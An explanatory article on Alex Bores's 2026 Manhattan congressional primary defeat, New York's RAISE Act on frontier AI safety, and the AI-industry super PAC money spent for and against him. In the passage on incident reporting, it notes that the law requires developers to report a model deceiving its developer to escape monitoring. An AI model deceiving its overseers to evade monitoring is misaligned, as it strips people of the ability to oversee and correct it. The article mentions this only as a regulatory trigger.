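# Alex Bores's 2026 primary defeat in New York's 12th district and the AI industry money spent on it

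## The seat, the voters and the rules on outside money

On 23 June 2026 Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that puts safety and disclosure duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Lasher had co-sponsored it. Groups funded by AI investors, executives and companies spent roughly $8 million to defeat Bores and $19 million to elect him, about $27 million in total.

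Leading the Future, a network of political committees, ran the campaign against Bores. Its main donors were the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The largest spender on Bores's side belonged to a rival network, Public First, whose nonprofit arm had received money from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Observers disagree about whether the advertising helped or hurt Bores. Much of that disagreement depends on who could vote in the primary, how New York counts the votes, and what a group that can raise and spend unlimited money may legally do for or against a candidate.

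### The district and the open seat

The 12th district covers Manhattan from 14th Street north to the top of Central Park. It has the highest per-capita income of any congressional district in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. In 2024 the Democratic incumbent, Jerry Nadler, beat the Republican Mike Zumbluskas by 80% to 19% (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*). For 2026 the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all rated the seat Solid or Safe Democratic (Ballotpedia, *New York's 12th Congressional District election, 2026*).

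In American congressional elections, each party picks a nominee in a primary, and the nominees then compete in a general election, which in 2026 fell on 3 November. The general election is close to a formality in a district like the 12th, where one party wins by sixty points, so the Democrats who voted in the June primary were in practice choosing the next member of Congress.

Control of the House of Representatives was not at stake, because a Democrat was going to succeed a Democrat. The AI donors on both sides were spending to influence which Democrat it would be. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, told Michigan Public that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI legislation in the next couple of years. She thought the committees mainly wanted to send a message to other politicians who might take a position on regulation.

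The seat came open because Nadler retired. He was 78 and had first been elected to Congress in 1992. On 1 September 2025 he told the New York Times that he would not run again, citing Joe Biden's experience in 2024 as a reason to make way for "generational change" (E&E News, *Nadler announces retirement, citing Biden's loss*). In a formal statement the next day, he said he had served "for more than 32 years" and that this term would be his last (Peller 2025, *Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler won't seek reelection in 2026*, ABC News).

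With no incumbent to beat, eight Democrats ran. Five of them matter for what follows:

- Alex Bores, 35, worked in software, including at the data-analysis company Palantir, before he won his Assembly seat in 2022. He entered the race in October 2025 and made AI regulation "the central pillar of his campaign", in the words of NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*.
- Micah Lasher won his Assembly seat in 2024, after working for Nadler, for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and for Governor Kathy Hochul.
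- Jack Schlossberg, a writer and social media personality, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.
- George Conway, a lawyer, co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes Donald Trump.
- Nina Schwalbe is a public-health specialist.

The other candidates were Christopher Diep, Laura Dunn and Patrick Timmins. As of April, Bores, Conway, Lasher and Schlossberg led them in polling, fundraising and local press attention, according to Ballotpedia. Having four serious candidates matters a good deal under New York's voting rules.

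### Who could vote, and how New York counts

New York holds closed primaries, so only voters enrolled in a party may vote in that party's primary. Registered voters who have not chosen a party cannot take part, according to the League of Women Voters of New York State (2026). The deadline to switch parties for the June primary was 14 February, according to Tompkins County's *Last day to change party enrollment is February 14* (2026). Early voting ran from 13 to 21 June, according to NYC Votes' *Candidates on your ballot*, and primary day was 23 June.

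Leading the Future had been spending against Bores since December, but Public First's spending for him began only in February, as NOTUS reported. By April it was too late for a registered Republican or independent won over by an advertisement to become eligible to vote in the June primary. The closed primary also limits what surveys about AI can show about this contest, because a poll of all Americans, or even of all Manhattan residents, includes many people who could not vote in it.

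Each Democrat could choose one candidate. Under *N.Y. Election Law Section 9-200*, as published by Public.Law, the candidate with the most votes becomes the party's nominee, even without a majority, and there is no runoff.

New York City's ranked-choice voting, which let voters rank up to five candidates in recent mayoral primaries, does not extend to Congress. It applies only to primaries and special elections for mayor, public advocate, comptroller, borough president and City Council, according to NYC Votes' *NYC uses ranked choice voting for local offices*. New Yorkers adopted the system in a 2019 ballot measure. When a local television reporter asked about the difference at an early-voting site, several Bronx voters had never heard of ranked-choice voting (Israel, 2026, *Ranked choice voting not on Bronx primary ballots, voters weigh in*).

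The choice between plurality and ranked-choice voting can change who wins. In a hypothetical race where four candidates get 36%, 30%, 20% and 14%, the first candidate would win under plurality. Under ranked choice, election officials would eliminate the fourth candidate and then the third, moving their ballots to whichever remaining candidate each voter had ranked higher. If 24 of those 34 percentage points went to the runner-up and 10 to the leader, the runner-up would win by 54% to 46%.

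Under plurality voting, an attack advertisement succeeds if it makes Bores a Democrat's second choice, even if that voter still likes him, because second choices count for nothing. An advertisement supporting a candidate likewise gains no votes by turning a hostile voter into a lukewarm one. Because the ballots don't record second choices, the official count cannot show whom Schlossberg's or Conway's supporters would have picked between Bores and Lasher.

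### Super PACs and independent expenditures

The law caps how much a donor can give directly to a candidate for Congress, and the donor's name goes into a public filing. For decades these rules limited what any one rich person could do in a House race. Katie Harbath, a consultant who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told Michigan Public that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mostly from executives' personal donations and company-run committees. She called the AI groups' more aggressive approach "a real experiment".

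Outside money of this kind is spent through super PACs, political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that companies and unions could spend without limit on elections. Super PACs emerged later that year from a follow-on case, *SpeechNow*, and action by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes this history.

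A super PAC may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but may not give money to candidates, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as prohibited donors. Organisers register a super PAC by filing a short form within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000, so a donor interested in a single race can have a committee running almost at once.

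Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines these as spending on a communication that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a named candidate, and that the spender did not coordinate with any candidate, campaign or party. The amount is unlimited. The campaign that benefits does not have to report the spending, so a candidate's own accounts can look modest while others spend many millions on that candidate's behalf.

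These rules depend on the ban on coordination. If a group coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the FEC treats the cost as an in-kind contribution, and the ordinary caps apply. If a company or union paid, the contribution is illegal at any size. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out the agency's three-part test for coordination. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the advertisement. Its content must be of a listed type, such as an advertisement that names a House candidate and runs in the district within 90 days of the primary. The payer and the campaign must also have had a listed kind of contact. For example, the campaign may have asked for the advertisement or helped decide its audience or timing, or the payer may have learned the campaign's plans in a substantial discussion or through a consultant who had worked for both within the previous 120 days.

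Bores therefore could not lawfully tell the groups supporting him what to say or when to say it. The restriction also covers a candidate's opponents, so a group attacking Bores could not plan its advertisements with Lasher's or Schlossberg's campaign.

The ban is looser than it sounds. Under the FEC's rules, most kinds of contact do not count as coordination if the information came from a public source, such as the candidate's own website. A campaign can therefore publish its candidate's life story and best arguments online, and a super PAC can use them in an advertisement without contacting the campaign. Requests from the campaign are still forbidden, because the exception does not cover them. "Independent" means that the two sides did not confer, though they may still want the same thing and know it.

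### When the public learns who paid

Super PACs report their spending much sooner than their donors. For the New York primary, groups had to report large independent expenditures within 48 hours up to 3 June and within 24 hours from 4 to 21 June, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. Reporters and rival campaigns could therefore follow the totals almost daily.

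Donors' names take longer to become public. The last regular report before the vote was due on 11 June and covered money received up to 3 June, according to the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*. For committees that report quarterly, the next report covered the period up to 30 June and was due on 15 July, according to the FEC's *July Quarterly Report notice for congressional committees, PACs and parties (2026)*. A donor who gave to one of these committees in the last three weeks of the race could stay unknown until three weeks after the vote.

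Some donors are never publicly named because they give through an advocacy nonprofit, a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may accept unlimited donations, need not publicly name its donors and may contribute to super PACs, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Dark Money?*. It may not give to candidates or parties. Electoral work also cannot be its primary activity, which people in the field often take to mean less than half its spending, according to the Center's *5 Ways Secret Money Makes Its Way into our Elections*. The Center, which campaigns for stricter disclosure, considers that limit vague and says federal regulators almost never enforce it.

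The nonprofit and the super PAC often have the same leaders and staff. Sludge's *The shell game donors use to hide their identities* (2026) says this arrangement, nicknamed "gray money", is increasingly common. The super PAC discloses its donors, but it lists the nonprofit as the donor. Allies of both parties use the arrangement. Future Forward PAC, which backed the Democratic ticket, raised nearly $400 million in the 2024 presidential race, and the Campaign Legal Center found that $205 million of that was cash and services from its affiliated nonprofit. On the Republican side, a nonprofit called Securing American Greatness gave $15 million to a super PAC that spent $7 million opposing Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

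A hypothetical dollar from a large donation, followed through the dates of the New York primary, shows how the rules fit together.

1. On 1 June an investor gives the dollar to an advocacy nonprofit. No public filing records her name.
2. On 5 June the nonprofit passes the dollar to its sibling super PAC, which reports quarterly.
3. On 8 June the super PAC spends it on a television advertisement urging Democrats to reject a candidate. The advertisement carries the super PAC's name.
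4. By 9 June the super PAC has reported the purchase. Anyone can now look up how much it spent and which candidate it opposed.
5. On 11 June the super PAC files its pre-primary list of donors. The list stops at 3 June, so the nonprofit is not on it.
6. On 23 June people vote.
7. On 15 July the super PAC files its next list and names the nonprofit as the source of the dollar. The investor's name is still nowhere.

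If she had given the dollar directly to the super PAC on 1 June, her name would have become public on 11 June, twelve days before the vote.

Whether the longer route is legal depends partly on the donor's intent. Political contributions generally have to be made in the name of their true source. The law firm Skadden warned in *2020 Election Year Issues* (2020) that a donor may be breaking the law if she gives to a nonprofit to hide that she is the source, on the understanding that the group will pass the money on. A donor who supports the nonprofit's work in general and lets its leaders decide how to use the money is much safer legally, though both gifts look the same in the FEC's records.

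Public First's nonprofit had no general duty to name its donors, but donors could disclose their gifts themselves. Anthropic announced its gift in February 2026, so its part in that network was public well before the primary.

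## 2025: the RAISE Act and the dispute over state AI laws

Bores introduced the RAISE Act, the law that drew AI donors to the 12th district, in the New York Assembly on 5 March 2025. He said he wrote it because AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Before introducing it, he sent two drafts to the leading developers. According to Bores in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, some groups responded in detail, while venture capital groups in California offered no real edits and later paid to fight the bill.

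State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the matching bill in the Senate. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has 41 names on its sponsor line, with Bores first and Lasher second.

The first Senate print of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It set fines at up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for repeat violations. Before the vote, legislators dropped the audits and employee protections and replaced the percentages with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The fixed maximums favoured the biggest developers, since a company that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have been fined $50 million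 for a first violation under the original bill.

Both houses passed the amended bill on 12 June 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans voted for it.

### The bill that passed in June

As passed, the amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The bill also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing power to make by "knowledge distillation",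 in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. It exempted universities doing academic research.

The bill was aimed at disasters, which it called "critical harm" and defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not cover everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad advice.

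Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish it with limited redactions. The protocol had to describe protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm and explain in detail how the developer tested for that risk. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

One sentence of the bill went beyond disclosure by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Bores described this as a rule against releasing models that a company's own tests had found too dangerous, but the text did not limit it to those models. New York's attorney general could have argued that a risk was unreasonable even if the company's tests had found nothing wrong. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer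 that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

### What Hochul changed

After a bill passes, New York's governor can send lawmakers a "redline", a marked-up text with proposed edits. The American Prospect likened this to a line-item veto, except that both sides have to agree to the edits. If they do, the governor can sign the bill as passed, and the legislature makes the changes the following year in a second law, called a chapter amendment.

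Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the language of SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed on 29 September. Lapowsky reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had seen the edits, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account from its own sources. SB 53 also deals with catastrophic risk, but mainly by making developers publish what they do about it. The American Prospect wrote that OpenAI and other technology companies had helped weaken the law before it passed.

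Leading the Future launched an advertisement attacking Bores over the bill that same week, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had frightened the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no effect on government decisions. Bores also had access to the governor because he had recently hosted a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. In the approval memo, Hochul explained the changes differently, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

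Lawmakers won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. She had proposed giving companies 15 days to report a serious incident, as California did. The deal restored the June bill's 72-hour deadline, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). It also created a state office to oversee the law. The chapter amendment passed the Senate by 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

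That second law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the June text and replaced it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing cost; distilled models costing over $5 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; no separate rule for distilled models |
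| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety document | Protocol with protections that would reduce the risk | Framework explaining "in detail" how the developer handles ten listed subjects |
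| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No bar on release; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
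| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The switch from computing costs to revenue exempted some developers from the main duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which was thought to be doing large training runs without selling anything. Under the final law, such a company still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework. The clause on fines also covers only large developers, so the text sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report. The distillation rule was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that removing it "let China off the hook".

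Part of the release bar survives indirectly. The attorney general can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company whose framework rules out releasing models above some level of danger can be fined for releasing one. But the company writes the framework and can change it later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, its top fine is higher, and its office can write further rules and charge developers for the cost of oversight. But California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, according to Government Technology, and New York's final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Which law is stronger depends on whether a regulator is more likely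 to learn of a danger from the company or from one of its employees.

### A stolen model, step by step

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Nobody has been hurt so far.

The June bill counted theft of the weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If it did, the developer would have had to report it to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

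Under the final law, the developer does not have to file an incident report with New York at this stage, because stolen weights are a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

Two weeks later, again at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer learns that the thieves have used the model to shut down a hospital's systems and that a patient has died as a result. Now the law applies:

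1. If the attack is still putting lives at imminent risk, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.
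3. If it learns more afterwards, it may file an amended report.

In California, a company would generally have 15 days to report the same death, but less time if more lives were at imminent risk. The public might not learn of the death from either New York filing, because incident reports to the office are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

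So the 72-hour reporting period that lawmakers won back starts later than it did in the June version, in most cases after someone has been hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The developer must report this even if no harm has followed, provided that the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

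### One national rule or fifty state ones

Industry groups had wanted Hochul to veto the bill. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, said it would stifle innovation without making anyone safer. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other AI bills. In some of the advertisements, the network warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in New York.

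They objected more broadly to states writing AI law. A developer releases one model for the whole country. If fifty states each define a dangerous model differently and set their own deadlines and paperwork, the developer has to satisfy all of them, which is hardest for a small company with few lawyers. Leading the Future's leaders described the RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork" that would slow American companies and help China overtake them. They wanted Congress to set a single standard.

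The argument about small companies applies poorly to the RAISE Act, since the June version exempted anyone who had spent less than $100 million on computing power and the final version puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The patchwork argument is stronger, but Hochul's rewrite addressed much of it. New York and California now use nearly the same definitions, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day one. The final law also lets the state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The burden on companies would grow if other states chose conflicting definitions, which New York's law does not prevent.

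Supporters argued that competition pushes AI developers to cut safety testing. Bores gave the example of a company that spends six months on testing and loses customers to a rival that spent three. Next time it also tests for three months, and then both cut further. A legal minimum would prevent this because no company could gain by going below it. Bores said OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had undercut one another on safety in this way. His criticism therefore covered both the company that would later fund his allies and the one whose president would fund his opponents.

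Bores responded to the warning that regulation drives business away by saying that Wall Street had stayed after New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because banks have many other reasons to be in New York. But the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model deployed in the state, wherever its developer is based, so a company that moved its office to Texas would still be covered unless it stopped offering its model to New Yorkers.

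Bores agreed with his opponents that a federal law would be best. "The optimal version is one that exists," he told Transformer. Gounardes said Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Adam Kovacevich, an opponent of the bill who runs the Chamber of Progress, acknowledged to NPR in June 2026 that there was interest in federal standards but that "little energy" was going into writing them before the midterms.

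The timing of a federal override therefore mattered more than the principle. If Congress overrode state laws while passing a national one, developers would exchange one set of duties for another. If it overrode them first, developers of frontier models would have no specific safety duties until a national law passed, and less reason to want one. A Republican bill in 2025 proposed to block state AI rules for ten years. In a statement on the New York State Senate website, the RAISE Act's sponsors called this "not innovation; it's abdication". The ban did not become law.

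### The White House acts alone

With no federal statute in place, President Trump tried to restrain the states through an executive order, which he signed on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes the patchwork argument and adds that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

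The order did not cancel any state law. It gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that would not agree to leave such laws unenforced.
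- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data-centre matters and a state's own use of AI. The listed exemptions did not cover laws on catastrophic risk, though the order allowed other topics to be added. The planned bill could therefore preempt the RAISE Act, whose disclosure rules also overlapped with the standard that the communications commission was to consider.

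Hochul signed the bill anyway. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, she said the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common standard while the federal government was failing to act. OpenAI, as a company, later took a similar view of the two laws. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cited both as evidence of a consensus, which it said Congress should now write into national law.

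### What Bores and Lasher wanted from Congress

In February 2026 Bores published an eight-part plan for federal AI law. Its main proposal for frontier models was a national RAISE Act with independent safety testing. This would go further than New York's final law, which requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. Bores also wanted developers to give regulators confidential information about what their models can do, and the government to plan for AI emergencies as it does for natural disasters.

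Most of the plan dealt with everyday concerns. According to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), it called for age checks and parental consent for AI tools, a national privacy law, penalties for malicious deepfakes, and protection for households against higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Companies would have to report job changes due to AI. A tax on large AI companies would fund an "AI dividend", which Bores described more fully in April as direct payments to Americans, along with money for job training and government oversight. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

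Leading the Future said it judged candidates by whether they supported a national framework, and Bores now had one of his own. He accused the group of using the idea as cover. "They don't want a national standard," he said in an NBC News interview reproduced in NBC News Clone's *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*. The group's strategist Josh Vlasto replied that Bores's original RAISE Act, "which was ultimately rejected", would have handcuffed the whole country's AI industry. The legislature had in fact passed that version by a wide margin, but Hochul insisted on replacing it.

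Lasher's record on the subject was close to Bores's. He co-sponsored the bill and, according to The Nation, had worked on a draft of it with Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator. The Nation also found the two candidates' AI platforms similar. Lasher went further than Bores on data centres, calling for a national moratorium on building them. He resented the credit Bores received. When a reporter asked him about AI for *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, published in Dollars & Sense, Lasher answered that only one candidate had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence" and had no backing from the big AI companies, and that it was not Bores.

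## August 2025 to June 2026: the campaign against Bores

Leading the Future went public in late August 2025, about ten weeks after the RAISE Act passed the New York legislature. The group promised to back candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose those who would hold back AI development, according to its launch release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before going national.

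Two political consultants ran the group. Zac Moffatt had founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto had been press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both Democrats. The pairing helped the group work in both parties' primaries, but NBC News found in October that its ties to Democratic operatives frustrated the Trump administration, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

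### Money pledged and money received

At its launch, the group said it had more than $100 million in commitments. It named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

About half that sum had reached the super PAC by the end of the year. In Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, the committee declared $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Apart from bank interest, all of it came from a handful of donors:

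- An Andreessen Horowitz company, A16Z Capital Management, gave $25 million on 22 August. The committee attributed half to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, which is why some reports call this the firm's money and others the founders'.
- Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September.
- Perplexity gave $100,000 on 22 August.

The network as a whole told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) counted $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left in the super PACs' filings. The difference could be money in the network's nonprofit, which does not report to the FEC, or pledges that donors had not yet paid, but the public filings don't show which. By April 2026 the claimed total had risen to $140 million, according to Axios'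 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC had meanwhile received another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

Leading the Future funded three main affiliates. On 15 December it gave $5 million each to Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. It had also given $500,000 to its nonprofit, Build American AI. In November, the nonprofit had announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). If it spent that much, most of the money came from sources other than the super PAC's 2025 gift, and it did not have to disclose them.

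The money for the advertisements against Bores is easier to trace because Think Big paid for them. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Conway gave $500,000 of that, and Leading the Future gave the rest.

### The Fairshake model

The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz had also helped fund, spent heavily in 2024 against politicians it considered hostile. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) puts Fairshake's spending at $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the California Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Vlasto had worked for Fairshake as an adviser and spokesperson.

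A group using this method can pressure many politicians by spending against one. Suppose 200 legislators are thinking about supporting an AI bill. Spending $10 million against each of them would cost $2 billion. If the group instead spends $10 million against one of them and that legislator loses, the other 199 have to consider whether the bill is worth the risk of being next, even though the group has spent nothing against them.

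For the threat to work, other politicians have to know why the group picked its target and believe that its money made a difference, but they don't need proof. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Trump carried comfortably, so he might have lost even without Fairshake's $40 million. But Congress became friendlier to crypto afterwards. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* noted that Senators Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, whom Fairshake had supported, both voted for a major crypto bill.

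Bores thought the method would work less well for AI. He argued in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that few people outside the crypto industry think about crypto, whereas "everybody is thinking about AI". By his reasoning, AI was more likely to influence how people voted. An industry group can more easily frighten legislators off an issue their voters aren't paying attention to.

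The Manhattan primary was also an odd place to demonstrate the power of money. One person familiar with AI political spending described the plan in the same article as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." In a field that size, a candidate will usually lose even if nobody attacks him. Leading the Future would therefore probably be able to claim a win, but Bores's defeat would be weak evidence that its advertisements had worked.

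### The first named target

Bores got a phone call on 16 November 2025 telling him that the group had chosen him as a target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million, he wrote in *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for The Nation.

Moffatt and Vlasto announced the choice on 17 November and gave the RAISE Act as their reason, calling it an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the bill, so the announcement put pressure on her as well as on Bores's campaign.

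Bores said instead that the donors were afraid of being regulated by someone who understood their business. He had a master's degree in computer science and had worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade. He had also beaten the industry once before. In The Nation, he wrote that the group's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Vlasto described the strategy more mildly, saying the first advertisement was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan group of sensible people and as part of a "doomer" movement that exaggerates the dangers of AI.

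These explanations are compatible. Leading the Future objected to the bill on policy grounds, and it could also expect an attack on the bill's author to get attention, particularly in a district with many journalists. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat in an informal group of about 20 technology-minded state lawmakers, said that many of them were watching Bores's race and that "we're all pretty nervous". She added that the pressure had made them more willing to help one another.

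Bores asked for donations the morning of the announcement, reasoning that being targeted would help him stand out in a crowded field. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, agreed that it had. But he said the attention would still be a net negative if the group spent $2 million on attack advertisements and Bores lost.

### December: the "patchwork" advertisement

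Before the advertising started, Bores predicted that the group would avoid the subject of AI, because polls showed the public wanted more regulation. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults favoured keeping AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

Bores was wrong about the first advertisement, which Think Big released in December 2025. In the 42-second spot, the narrator attacked the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would stifle innovation and cost New York jobs without keeping people safe. The ad showed Bores's face looming over the state capitol and used the slogan "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress."

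The spot also tied him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how charitable giving can do the most good. Some of its members believe that AI could threaten human survival. The spot showed a New York Times report that supporters of the movement had attended the fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Hochul, and then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive who had funded effective altruist causes before going to prison for fraud. Vlasto said he thought he had put Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit.

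Bores did have support from people worried about AI. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. His link to Bankman-Fried was much weaker, because it was only that both men had supporters or friends in the same movement.

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing this advertisement, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). That is a small sum for television in New York. At the same time, American Mission spent more than $700,000 on a spot that praised Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas, and did not mention AI. The Bores advertisement may have been aimed mostly at politicians and reporters. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group funded partly by AI sceptics, thought so, and said the first spot was meant to show what gets a politician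 into trouble with Leading the Future, and the second to show how much trouble it could be.

### January: Palantir and ICE

As Bores had predicted, the second advertisement attacked him over his time at Palantir, which sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The 30-second advertisement cost $326,000 and began running on television and online around 23 January 2026. The narrator said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". Another line, quoted in Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, was "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

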